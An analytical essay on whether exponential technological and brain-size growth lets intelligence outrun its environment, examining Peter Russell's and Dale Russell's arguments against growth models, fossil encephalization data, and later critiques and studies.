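# Exponential technological growth and whether intelligence outruns its environment

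## The argument and the growth laws it relies on

If technology keeps growing exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, two civilisations that began at slightly different times should soon differ enormously in what they can do, and each may grow faster than its surroundings can support or adapt to. This claim appears in work on extraterrestrial intelligence and in popular writing on accelerating change, and two authors have each argued for large parts of it.

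Dale A. Russell (1937–2019) was an American-Canadian palaeontologist who spent most of his career on dinosaurs. In papers from 1981 and 1983, he fitted growth curves to the evolution of the brain and drew conclusions about intelligence on other planets. His book *Islands in the Cosmos* (2009) widened this into a thesis about the direction of life's history. Peter Russell writes about consciousness and the human future. Acceleration is his main theme, which he took up in the book *The White Hole in Time*, later *Waking Up in Time*, and in two essays. The longer essay, *The Evolutionary Explosion*, dates from the late 2010s, judging by its remark that the late 2020s were ten years off. He then shortened it into *The Exponential Explosion*. The two men's works are independent, with Dale Russell's based on fossil skulls and Peter Russell's on the history of invention.

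### Six steps

The whole argument, which neither man sets out in this form, runs as follows.

1. Capability grows in proportion to the capability that already exists.
2. The growth lasts for many doublings.
3. Civilisations start at different times.
4. So their capabilities soon differ greatly.
5. The environment supplies resources, or adapts, more slowly than capability grows.
6. So intelligence tends to outrun its environment.

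"Capability" here means what a civilisation can do, measured by a proxy such as the energy it controls or the calculations it can perform. The first four steps compare civilisations with each other. The last two compare a civilisation with its surroundings, and they can fail while the first four hold. For example, a civilisation might use more efficient machines to increase its computing power a thousandfold without using more energy. It would be far ahead of a younger neighbour but would put no new strain on its planet. The last two steps can also hold without the first four, since a civilisation alone in the universe could still exhaust its planet.

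Peter Russell's case is close to that last one. He argues for steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 and does not need a second civilisation. His version of step 1 is that innovation breeds innovation. In *The Evolutionary Explosion*, he traces this process to three human traits that reinforced one another: a large brain, a dexterous hand and speech. He notes that whales and dolphins are intelligent and communicate a great deal but, without hands, never became significant tool-users, while other primates have hands but never learned to speak. Once all three traits came together, better tools led to better knowledge, which led to better tools.

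On step 2, Peter Russell grants in *The Exponential Explosion* that no exponential growth continues forever and that population or energy use may well reach a limit. But he expects the general pattern of ever faster change to persist, moving into other areas when one is exhausted. He supports this partly with an analogy, writing that explosions do not suddenly revert to a slow burn. The analogy is a poor one for his purpose, because a charge of gunpowder burns quickly and then stops when the powder is gone. For step 5, he points to people consuming resources faster than nature replaces them and to people and institutions that cannot adjust in time, and concludes that technological civilisations are short-lived.

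Dale Russell's argument is a biological counterpart of steps 1 and 2. Swartz (2009), in *On the “Duel” Nature of History*, a review of *Islands in the Cosmos*, summarises it as the claim that positive feedback and competition among organisms raise the rate of evolution over time, along with the activity and behavioural complexity of animals, so that sentient beings are a natural outcome. The idea had reached astronomers much earlier. Frank Drake, who had run the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, welcomed Russell's brain measurements as evidence of a steady upward trend. Drake (1981), in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth*, took them to mean that intelligence should appear wherever initial conditions and time are sufficient.

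Biologists have been more skeptical. Swartz objects that an organism's development and ancestry channel the variation on which selection can act, and that chance events influence evolution at every level. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, attributes the brain trend to a selection effect. Even if the trend is real, it concerns brains over millions of years, and extending it to technology over centuries requires a further argument. Dale Russell's account does not lead naturally to step 6 either. He suggested that large brains tend to free animals from environmental limits, as when large-brained birds and mammals from the land moved into the seas and polar regions. That is also a way of outrunning an environment, but a much more favorable one than Peter Russell has in mind.

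*Terrestrial biological evolution and its implication for SETI*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, makes a clearer case for steps 3 and 4. It starts from the acceleration of brain evolution and argues that brains more complex than ours are conceivable, with abilities that differ in kind from human ones, roughly as a person's differ from a dog's. If so, picturing advanced civilisations as separated only by distance is too narrow.

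### Exponential growth

Step 1 is a statement about a rate, and it translates directly into a differential equation. Write N for capability and t for time. Then dN/dt, the speed at which N is changing, is proportional to N:

dN/dt = rN

The constant r is the growth rate. The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The quantity grows if r is positive, shrinks if r is negative, and stays constant if r is zero.

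Ecologists use the same equation for populations. *Exponential Model*, a set of lecture notes on population ecology, lists among the equation's assumptions that all organisms are identical and that the environment is constant. Anyone who uses the exponential law for steps 1 and 2 therefore assumes an environment that does not impede growth, while step 5 introduces one that does. The steps are consistent as long as the environment impedes growth only late in the process, but the equation cannot describe the moment at which intelligence outruns its environment.

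A growing quantity of this kind has a constant doubling time, equal to 0.693 divided by r. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. In Peter Russell's example, a dollar invested at 10% a year becomes $2.59 after ten years, $117 after fifty and $13,781 after a hundred. The rule gives a doubling time of 7 years, and the exact figure is 7.3, so the dollar doubles nearly fourteen times in a century.

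In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) describe the doubling time as the usual way to express a technology's progress, whether in performance or in performance per dollar. Their standard case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years, which corresponds to growth of 41% to 59% a year. The rule of 70 is inaccurate at such rates (it would give doubling times of about 14 to 20 months), so the exact formula is needed.

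Peter Russell's other example is the old story of the chessboard. A king must put one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the sixty-fourth. Russell gives the result as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, which is the total for the whole board; the last square alone holds about half of that. His figure for the weight, 45 trillion tons, also looks about a hundred times too high if a grain weighs some 25 milligrams. Neither slip affects the point that each doubling puts one more grain on the new square than all the earlier squares hold together.

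*Deforestation and world population sustainability*, a mathematical study of whether civilisation can survive the loss of its forests, provides a yardstick for what counts as "many" doublings. It measures technological level by energy consumption, which it puts at about 10¹³ watts for humanity today and roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts for a civilisation that captured most of the output of a star like the Sun. Going from the first figure to the second takes about 45 doublings. At 2% growth a year, consumption doubles every 35 years, so this would take about 1,600 years of uninterrupted growth.

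The same study allows for interruptions. Its equation is dT/dt = αTξ(t), where T is the technological level, α is the growth rate, and ξ(t) is a random switch that takes the value 1 or 0. Technology grows exponentially while the switch is at 1 and stops growing while it is at 0. Step 1 therefore does not require uninterrupted growth. If the switch is on half the time, the 45 doublings take twice as long.

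The usual way to show exponential growth is a semi-log plot, whose vertical axis is logarithmic. Equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The doubling on the chessboard looks flat on ordinary axes for fifty-odd squares and then almost vertical, but on a semi-log plot it is a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

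In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, Sharov (2006) plotted the logarithm of the size of the functional, non-repeated genome in major groups of organisms against the time each group originated, and fitted a straight line. The slope corresponds to a 7.8-fold increase per billion years, or a doubling about every 340 million years. Extending such a line backwards places the origin of life some 10 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov treats this as a reason to consider that life came to Earth from elsewhere, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the line was straight before the data begin.

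### Logistic and hyperbolic growth

Add a ceiling to the exponential equation and it becomes the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, which for a population is the number that the environment can support. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. This is why *Exponential Model* describes r in the logistic case as the growth rate at very low density, where the environment offers no resistance. As N approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero. The curve is S-shaped on ordinary axes, and on a semi-log plot it starts as a straight line, then bends and flattens.

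Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the other direction, because the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. The simplest version is

dN/dt = aN²

with a constant a. The percentage rate is now aN, so a quantity that has doubled also grows at double the rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Halving intervals have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The solution, N(t) = N₀/(1 − aN₀t), reaches infinity on that date. On a semi-log plot the curve bends upwards and becomes vertical. Nothing physical can follow it all the way, so a hyperbolic law that fits the past well also carries the date by which it must have failed.

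In the table below, each quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after about ten years. The exponential keeps doubling every ten years, the logistic curve has the same r and a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has a = 0.05.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | infinite |
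| 60 | 64 | 39 | – |
| 100 | 1,024 | 91 | – |

At year 10 the exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves differ by about 1%, so they would be hard to tell apart with imperfect measurements. The hyperbolic formula stops giving meaningful values around year 20, and by year 100 the exponential quantity is eleven times the logistic one.

An upward bend on a semi-log plot does not prove that growth is hyperbolic, because "double exponential" growth, in which the percentage rate rises exponentially, also bends upwards. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives double exponential growth by assuming that knowledge accumulates at a rate at least proportional to existing knowledge. This growth is faster than any ordinary exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, stays finite at every date.

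### What Peter Russell means by "exponential"

In *The Evolutionary Explosion*, Peter Russell correctly gives the strict definition of exponential growth and notes that population growth does not satisfy it. He then says that he will use the word in an everyday sense, for "exponential-like growth" in which positive feedback produces a similar accelerating pattern. This is a fair enough choice for an essay meant to stop readers from thinking linearly. It causes trouble when he draws conclusions about the far future, because several growth laws produce this pattern but have different long-run outcomes.

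Peter Russell's own illustrations imply growth that is faster than exponential. He imagines that the next twenty years might bring as much change as the previous fifty, that as much again might follow in ten years, and then as much again in perhaps five. These are his rough figures, and he places the later ones after the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The first step is compatible with exponential growth, since a quantity growing at about 2.8% a year adds as much in the next twenty years as it did in the last fifty. But that quantity would then need about thirteen years to add the same amount again, then nine, then seven. These intervals shrink more and more slowly and continue indefinitely, while Russell's halve each time. If the halving continues, the intervals (20 + 10 + 5 and so on) add up to forty years, and all future change has to happen within that time. Russell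 says that the futurists' "singularity" is a break in historical patterns and not a true mathematical infinity, but a sequence of halving intervals does lead to a mathematical singularity.

In *The Exponential Explosion*, Peter Russell also allows that the rate of change may have an upper limit, in which case innovation would continue at a high speed without getting any faster. That would be linear growth, in which the same amount is added every year, the percentage rate falls as the total rises, and the line flattens on a semi-log plot. Russell still thinks such a world would be hard to live in, and he may be right, but exponential growth would not be the reason.

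How much of the six-step argument survives depends on which of these laws holds. Under strict exponential growth, an older civilisation stays ahead of a younger one by the same factor for as long as the growth lasts. If both follow logistic curves with the same ceiling, the younger one eventually catches up, so the great difference in step 4 is temporary. Under hyperbolic growth, the older civilisation's lead increases without limit as it approaches the date when its curve becomes infinite, and the law doesn't describe what happens after that.

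Steps 5 and 6 are affected even more. If the environment sets the ceiling in the logistic equation, growth slows as resources tighten, and the civilisation settles at a level the environment can support. For a breakdown to occur, Peter Russell needs growth that doesn't slow until something fails, perhaps because the environment responds only after a delay. Positive feedback alone cannot produce this, since the logistic equation contains the same feedback term, rN, throughout. The logistic curve in the table adds more each year than the year before until about year 66, when it passes half its ceiling. Until then it fully fits his description of "exponential-like" growth. It then slows and levels off at 100 without a crash.

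## Dale Russell's measurements of brain evolution

Only measurements can show which of these growth laws holds. Dale Russell presented some in 1981, in a chapter of the NASA volume *Life in the Universe*. They come mostly from fossil skulls and concern the biological form of steps 1 and 2, namely whether the most developed brains on Earth have grown at a constant percentage rate, and for how long. Russell warned that the data were imprecise and incomplete and that his remarks were largely speculative.

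### How he measured encephalization

An elephant's brain is far heavier than a person's, partly because a larger body has larger organs with more cells, and regulating them takes more nerve cells. To compare animals, Dale Russell had to take out the body's share. He used a formula from Harry Jerison, who had spent decades measuring the volumes of living and fossil skulls:

E = kP^(2/3)

E is the weight of the brain and P the weight of the body, both in grams. The factor k is the part of brain size that body weight does not explain. If one animal weighs eight times as much as another and has the same k, its brain is four times as heavy. If its brain is instead eight times as heavy, its k is twice the other's. On Jerison's scale, the average living mammal has a value of 1. Dale Russell wanted a scale for the whole history of animals, so he gave the value 1 to lower invertebrates such as annelid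 worms and insects.

He also treated k as a measure of intelligence, so that an animal twice as encephalized counted as twice as intelligent. He cited in support a 1977 study by Riddell and Corl, which found that mammals with more neurons beyond the body's needs learn better. Some later findings fit this assumption poorly. Rospars (2013), in *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*, cites a study by Deaner and colleagues (2007) in which overall brain size predicted the cognitive ability of non-human primates better than encephalization did. He also cites an experiment by Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2012) in which honeybees mastered two abstract concepts at once, although Dale Russell's scale puts insects at 1 and humans at 354. It seems safer to read the scale as a measure of encephalization and leave open how intelligence varies with it.

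Dale Russell's table has fifteen entries, each the highest level known for its date. It starts with invertebrates, followed by early jawed fishes (400 million years ago), a mammal-like reptile (225 million), a primitive mammal (150 million) and the dinosaur *Stenonychosaurus* (75 million). *Stenonychosaurus* was a small animal from Alberta with forward-facing eyes and grasping hands. The later entries are an early relative of the primates, a hoofed mammal, several primates and four hominids (humans and their extinct close relatives). The table below gives six of the fifteen entries. The value of 40 for *Rooneya*, a fossil primate at the level of living mammals, follows from Russell's statement that *Australopithecus* stood 3.39 times higher. The last column gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

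| Animal | Million years ago | Level | Doubling time since the row above (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower invertebrates | 700 | 1 | – |
| *Rooneya* | 35 | 40 | 125 |
| *Australopithecus* | 5 | 136 | 17 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 | 177 | 7.1 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.5 | 245 | 1.7 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.25 | 354 | 2.4 |

The doubling time in the last column drops from 125 million years to about 2 million, whereas exponential growth would keep it constant. Over the whole period, then, the record rose much faster than an exponential. The drop partly reflects the length of the intervals, because a long interval averages bursts of change together with pauses. The hominid burst is still unusual. Russell notes that the average level doubled among hominids within the last 2 million years, whereas the last doubling among mammals as a whole took 45 million years.

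### What he inferred

Dale Russell plotted the fifteen points and saw two straight stretches that met about 230 million years ago, near the time of the end-Permian mass extinction. The rise that led to humans lay on the younger stretch, so in his view it continued a trend more than 200 million years old. If the older rate had continued, some animal would have reached a human level 60 million years ago. At the younger rate, getting from primitive animals to the human level would have taken 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

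Russell tentatively attributed the change to a shortage of nutrients in the sea, where the early animals in his data lived. Once plants and animals had established themselves on land, they may have kept nutrients that rivers had previously carried to the oceans, and marine brains would then have evolved more slowly. He also listed other conditions that seem to favor encephalization, including warmth, a varied environment, an active way of life and a high metabolic rate. Isolation on a small landmass and reliance on armor or poison seem to hinder it. He said the list came from his own fallible intuition, since the data did not yet allow a statistical test.

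Russell concluded from these inferences that human-like intelligence could not have evolved on Earth without the fast early phase, and that the origin of life is much more probable than the origin of higher intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Drake's reading of the same measurements, in which intelligence should appear wherever there is enough time. Drake later told Lineweaver that even the mass extinctions had not set back the growth of brains, but Russell thought that the average level among land vertebrates may have stayed the same for 10 million years after the extinction of the dinosaurs.

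### The time axis

The figure of 20 billion years looks impossible given the table. Going from 1 to 354 takes about 8.5 doublings, which over 20 billion years would mean one doubling every 2.4 billion years. Yet the more recent period includes a doubling that took only 2 million years.

The explanation lies in the graph. Dale Russell used logarithmic scales for both axes and counted time backwards from the present. Write L for the level of encephalization and τ for the time before the present. A straight line on such a graph has the equation

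L = Cτ^(−m)

where C is a constant and m is the steepness of the line. The percentage growth rate along this line is m/τ, which is not constant. It doubles every time τ halves, and it becomes infinite when τ reaches zero. With m = 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic curve of the previous section, with its date of infinity set at the present day.

A line from level 1 at 20 billion years ago to level 354 at 250,000 years ago has m = 0.52. The table's entries from *Rooneya* to *Homo sapiens* give a similar value, 0.44, so the 20 billion years very probably came from extending a line of this kind. The "older rate" is then also the steepness of a line, which needs m = 2.4 to pass through level 1 at 700 million years ago and level 354 at 60 million.

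His claim that intelligence could have arrived 60 million years ago comes from the choice of axis, not from holding a growth rate constant. On the steeper line, the level 230 million years ago was about 14 and was growing by roughly 1% per million years. At that constant percentage rate, reaching a human level would have taken another 310 million years, which puts it about 80 million years in our future. The line gives the earlier date only because its percentage growth rate keeps rising.

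The axis also accounts for a discrepancy in Dale Russell's forecast. He projected human evolution 900,000 years ahead and arrived at a brain about three times its present volume. He worked out some of the consequences: life spans nearly twice as long, babies born at an earlier stage of development, and a brain that uses almost a third of the body's energy instead of a fifth. But at one doubling every 2 million years, the brain would grow only about 1.4 times larger (2^0.45) in 900,000 years. A threefold increase would require a doubling every 570,000 years.

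He made the projection by adding 900,000 years to the age of every entry and redrawing the graph, as a palaeontologist living at that future date would. *Homo sapiens* moves from 0.25 to 1.15 million years before the new present, and *Australopithecus* from 5 to 5.9 million. On a logarithmic axis, the old entries hardly move, but a wide gap opens at the recent end, and the extended line rises across it. The best-fitting line through the four shifted hominids has m = 0.60. At 250,000 years before the new present, where *Homo sapiens* was in the original table, the line gives a level of about 890, or 2.5 times the present one. At 190,000 years, it gives 3 times the present level.

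The logarithmic axis therefore explains the difference between 1.4 and 3. But nothing determines where on the line to take the reading. The factor is 4.4 at 100,000 years before the new present, about 17 at 10,000 years, and more than 4,000 at one year.

An axis of this kind makes growth seem to peak now, whatever the data, because any rising straight line on it has its highest growth rate at the date from which the years are counted. Someone who drew such a line 50 million years ago would have concluded that evolution was fastest then. The axis also magnifies recent events. The period from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* takes up about 38% of the graph's width but less than 1% of its time span. True exponential growth does not depend on the observer in this way, because adding 900,000 years to every date does not change the doubling time.

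### The 1983 paper

Two years later, Dale Russell generalized the claim in *Exponential evolution*. In his view, several measures of biological complexity, including the highest level of brain development, increase exponentially over intervals of a million to a billion years. Interactions among organisms drive the process, and physical conditions determine how long it takes to reach a given level.

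He drew two time scales from this. Other organisms on Earth could reach a human level within about 10 million years. And if life occurs throughout the cosmos, higher intelligence should become more common than it is now within about a billion years. (The same paper contrasts accelerating biology with a physical universe that changes ever more slowly.)

Based on Russell's earlier data, his estimate of 10 million years works only for a lineage that evolves nearly as fast as the hominids did, or for one already well ahead of the average. An average mammal, at level 40, needs a little over three doublings to reach 354. This takes about 140 million years at the rate he gives for mammals in general, one doubling in 45 million years, and about 6 million at the hominid rate. A lineage now at the level of *Australopithecus* would need only 1.4 doublings, so it could take 7 million years over each.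 Ten million years is a reasonable estimate of how fast brains can grow under unusual selection, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular lineage will come under such selection.

The billion-year figure is harder to assess. It assumes that life elsewhere follows a rising curve like Earth's, but in 1981 Dale Russell derived a time scale of 20 billion years from Earth's curve. Such a large change in outlook within two years, based on much the same fossils, suggests that the fossils do not constrain the answer very tightly.

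Dale Russell and Ron Séguin had already produced the "dinosauroid", a humanoid creature that a large-brained dinosaur might have evolved into. *Humanoid Dinosaurs Revisited Again*, an article that draws on Russell's correspondence, describes the project as a seemingly inevitable outcome of his interests, because his writings on brain size, dinosaurs and intelligent aliens overlapped so much.

### The hindsight objection

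The dinosauroid is a good example of what Lineweaver calls the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes take over once humans have declined. According to this hypothesis, there is an "intelligence niche" that other species will move into if given the chance. Lineweaver thinks the fossil record does not support the hypothesis.

Lineweaver's main objection concerns how people come to plot brain size in the first place. Every species has some trait in which it is extreme, and tracing that trait back through the species' ancestors will almost certainly seem to show a trend, because the ancestors were less extreme. Elephants, for example, have longer noses than their living relatives, and their ancestors' noses get shorter further back in time. A plot of their "nasalization quotient" would rise steadily towards the modern elephant, but nobody would infer that life in general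 tends towards long noses. Humans also have unusually small olfactory lobes, which process smell, and the same method could be used to derive a universal trend towards smaller ones.

Lineweaver criticized a graph by Jerison that follows groups of vertebrates over 200 million years. He pointed out that some of its lines represent one species, such as humans or dolphins, while others represent thousands. He also redrew the graph without birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores, the three other groups whose encephalization rose after they branched off from the human line. The only increase left was on the line to humans.

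Dale Russell's table is less exposed to this objection than Jerison's graph because he looked for the highest level at each date, whichever animal held it. His entries include a dinosaur and a hoofed mammal, neither of which is our ancestor. But hindsight enters his table in two other ways. He chose to measure brains, the trait in which his own species is extreme, and every entry from the last 5 million years is a hominid. The table has no whales or dolphins, although Lineweaver puts dolphins alongside humans at the top of the scale today. If a fossil dolphin more than 5 million years old belonged in the table at a high level, the record would have risen earlier and the hominid burst would look smaller.

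Defenders of the trend usually reply that large brains evolved several times independently, and Lineweaver's figures do show this. The last common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 310 million years ago and had an encephalization below 0.1 on Jerison's scale. Birds now have a value of about 0.8 and humans about 8. The common ancestor of humans and dolphins lived about 85 million years ago and had a value of about 0.2.

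He denies that such cases are independent evidence of a universal pressure towards intelligence, because dolphins and humans shared billions of years of ancestry before they separated, including some 500 million years of shared genes for building and adjusting a brain. He compares these genes to toggle switches. Thousands of species with the same switches will sometimes flip the same ones even without such a pressure, and an extraterrestrial organism would not have these switches.

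The argument affects Dale Russell's two time scales differently. It undermines the billion-year forecast, which extends the pattern on Earth to the whole cosmos. If anything, it strengthens the case for other animals on Earth. They share the switches, so a second lineage with a human-sized brain is easier to imagine here than on a planet where life began separately.

Lineweaver recounts an older exchange between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan on some of the same questions. Sagan held that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Mayr answered that if so, more organisms should have become smart, whereas intelligence evolved in just one of more than 28 animal phyla (the broadest groupings of animals), with cephalopods such as the octopus as a doubtful second case. Sagan replied that bacteria-like organisms did evolve smartness, since they are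 our ancestors. Lineweaver rightly sides with Mayr. The relevant organisms are those whose lineages did not lead to us, and some 3 billion years of evolution produced no high intelligence in them.

### Growth without a drive

Even if Dale Russell's table is complete and the record has risen for 700 million years, the rise need not mean that anything pushes brains to grow. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued this in his book *Full House* (1996), using a drunkard who staggers along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunkard is as likely to step one way as the other, but the wall stops him on one side, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Life similarly began close to the minimum possible complexity and could spread only toward greater complexity, so the most complex organism becomes more complex over time even if the typical organism hardly changes.

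Gould's argument explains why a record should rise, but not whether it can rise exponentially. A small model can settle that. The model starts with one lineage whose brain size is 1, the smallest possible. In every round, each lineage splits in two. Each new lineage's brain size then has a one-in-four chance of doubling and a one-in-four chance of halving, and otherwise stays the same. A lineage at size 1 that would have halved stays at 1. Apart from this floor, nothing in the model favors large brains.

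After n rounds there are 2^n lineages. The expected number whose brain size has reached exactly 2^k is C(2n+1, n+k+1)/2^n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table gives the median size and the largest size that at least one lineage should have reached or passed.

| Rounds | Lineages | Median size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 128 |
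| 15 | 32,768 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 16,384 |

The largest brain goes through 3, 7, 11 and 14 doublings, which is nearly a straight line on a semi-log plot, while the median lineage goes through two doublings in twenty rounds. (In a simulation, the largest brain would usually be a little smaller, because related lineages share their early history.) A palaeontologist who recorded only the largest brain of each period would find nearly perfect exponential growth, even though no lineage has any tendency to grow.

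This happens because the growing number of lineages offsets the improbability of an extreme brain size in any one of them. Suppose the number of lineages grows exponentially at a rate λ, and the variance of the logarithm of brain size increases by σ² per unit of time. At time t, the expected number of lineages whose log brain size exceeds x is then roughly e^(λt − x²/(2σ²t)). This number equals one when x = σ√(2λ)·t, which is roughly the logarithm of the record brain size. Since that logarithm is proportional to time, the record itself grows exponentially.

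This works only while the number of lineages grows exponentially. If the number levels off, the logarithm of the record grows at most in proportion to the square root of time, and the line on the semi-log plot flattens. The model also never produces the shortening doubling times in Dale Russell's table. Diffusion could account for a steady rise over hundreds of millions of years, but explaining the hominid burst requires something more, such as a lineage that for some reason changed much faster than others.

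### What recent brain data show

One can distinguish a drive from diffusion by looking at groups already well away from the lower limit. If their brains still grow more often than they shrink, something other than the limit is responsible. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) ran a similar test in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, using brain and body weights for 1,504 mammals.

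Venditti and colleagues first had to correct Jerison's formula, which gives a straight line when brain and body weight are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Biologists have argued for decades about the slope of that line. The team found that a curve fits better, because as mammals get heavier, each increase in body mass brings a smaller increase in brain mass. This effect differs by about 44% between the smallest and largest mammals. A single curve for all mammals also fitted better than separate straight lines for each order (a large group such as the primates or the rodents). A fixed exponent therefore makes large species look less encephalized than they are. Dale Russell used one exponent for everything from insects to apes, so some of the differences in his table may reflect differences in body size. The study covered only mammals, so the size of this error in other animals is unknown.

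Using the corrected measure, they estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammalian family tree, then added up the change along the path from the root to each living species. Species with a history of rapid change should have larger relative brain sizes than the rest if brain size has mostly increased, but not if increases and decreases have been equally likely.

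Mammals as a whole showed the second pattern. But when Venditti and colleagues let the trend differ between orders, they found it only in rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. The Marsh–Lartet rule, the long-standing idea that relative brain size increases throughout mammalian evolution, therefore does not hold for mammals in general.

In primates, however, the brain became larger on more than 80% of branches, while the body became larger on fewer than 65%. Venditti and colleagues conclude that selection produced a sustained increase in relative brain size among primates for over 55 million years. Unbiased diffusion would not produce this trend. Hindsight about the human line would not explain it either, because the trend runs through the whole order. The new data also conflict with Lineweaver's redrawn graph, in which the lines for monkeys and apes stay flat after they separate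 from the human line. Lineweaver was probably wrong about primates, though he was right about mammals in general.

Relative brain size changed at a median of 23 times the background rate for mammals on the branch that leads to humans. The rate was about 21 times background on the branch to Temminck's mouse, 16 times on the branch to the two living elephants and 9 times on the branch to the bowhead whale. Fast evolution of relative brain size is therefore not unique to the ancestors of a technological species. These rates measure change in either direction, so the branches need not all have led to larger brains.

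This result gives mixed support to Dale Russell's argument. His record could hardly have risen as it did without the primates, and they do seem to have had a drive towards larger brains. But a drive found in three orders of mammals is much less than the widespread tendency of animals to become more intelligent that he saw in the fossil record. Venditti and colleagues list several possible causes of the primates' difference, including social life, diet, and the use of depth vision to control grasping hands. If the cause is something like the last of these, it may depend on a body plan that few other groups have.

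### Rospars's defence

Rospars, whose paper on biological evolution and SETI appeared in the previous section, is the most thorough defender of the trends. He asks what fraction of life-bearing planets produce intelligent life, a term in Drake's equation for estimating the number of detectable civilisations. Several leading evolutionary biologists consider this fraction extremely small.

Rospars bases his case on measurements other than relative brain size. They cover the size, diversity and number of levels of organisation of living things, along with the overall size of brains and the number and size of their components. He considers these trends real and general, and thinks many critics have misread them, partly by concentrating on mere "complexity". He therefore concludes that there is no compelling argument for an exceedingly small fraction.

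The breadth of this evidence is an advantage, because absolute brain size can rise as bodies grow even where relative brain size stays flat. If Deaner and colleagues are right about primates, absolute size is the more relevant measure of ability. The 2024 findings therefore do not refute Russell, although they remove relative brain size in mammals from the list of general trends. His conclusion is also modest. Accepting that the arguments for a tiny fraction are weak gives no reason to think the fraction is large. Gould's point also applies to most of Russell's measurements, since diffusion from a lower limit would produce a rise in the largest bodies or the most complex organisms.

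*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) supports Russell on different grounds. The hard-steps model treats human-like intelligence as the outcome of one or more very improbable evolutionary events. The reassessment doubts that human intelligence is singular enough to need such an explanation, since biologists have found tool use in many species, including crows. It grants that humans innovate with tools to a much higher degree. The two sides dispute whether that is a difference of degree or a hard step, and the evidence of tool use in crows does not settle the question. *Evolution of Man and Its Implications for General Principles of the Evolution*, a chapter in the same NASA volume as Russell's, had taken the opposite view, that intelligent animals may well evolve on other planets but cognition is distinct from intelligence and may be quite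 rare. If so, even an accurate curve of encephalization would not show when a species becomes able to build a radio telescope.

*Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, a paper from January 2026, describes the growth of complexity over the last 4 billion years as approximately linear for many features of organisms. Extending the line backwards puts the origin of life several billion years before the Earth formed, which raises the same doubt as Sharov's analysis of genomes. The paper is presented as a description of patterns, not a testable hypothesis, and it concerns organisms in general, so it cannot confirm or refute a curve for brains. But neither a straight line nor Sharov's constant exponential has a percentage growth rate that rises over time. The acceleration in Dale Russell's table comes mainly from its last few entries, which all belong to one small branch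 of the primates.

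## Whether technology grows exponentially

Dale Russell's table ends 250,000 years ago, before almost everything that counts as technology, so steps 1 and 2 need separate evidence for technology. In *The Evolutionary Explosion*, Peter Russell defines what is accelerating as the rate at which new things appear in the world, whether species, tools or social customs. He thinks this acceleration would have happened whatever route history had taken, and he proposes that it happens because innovation builds on innovation. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation for much the same mechanism, in which one number determines whether growth is exponential, slower than exponential or much faster.

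### The idea-production equation

The equation relates new ideas to the people looking for them and to the ideas that already exist:

dA/dt = cRA^φ

A is the stock of ideas (the level of technology), R is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is zero, existing ideas make no difference, and a given number of researchers adds the same amount every year. If φ is positive, a larger stock makes each researcher more productive. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, perhaps because people found the easy ones first. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cRA^(φ−1).

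When φ is exactly 1, A drops out and the growth rate is cR. A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

When φ is below 1 and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. A then grows linearly if φ is 0, or with the square of time if φ is 0.5. Growth stays exponential only if the number of researchers grows exponentially. If that number grows at a rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by 2% a year.

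When φ is above 1, a constant number of researchers produces hyperbolic growth. In the formula, the level of technology becomes infinite after 1/((φ − 1)g) years, where g is its current growth rate. At 2% growth and a φ of 1.5, this takes a century.

In the table below, technology starts at 1, grows by 2% a year at first, and has a constant number of researchers.

| φ | Level after 50 years | Level after 90 years | Level after 200 years | Growth rate in year 50 |
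|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6 | 55 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 100 | – | 4% |

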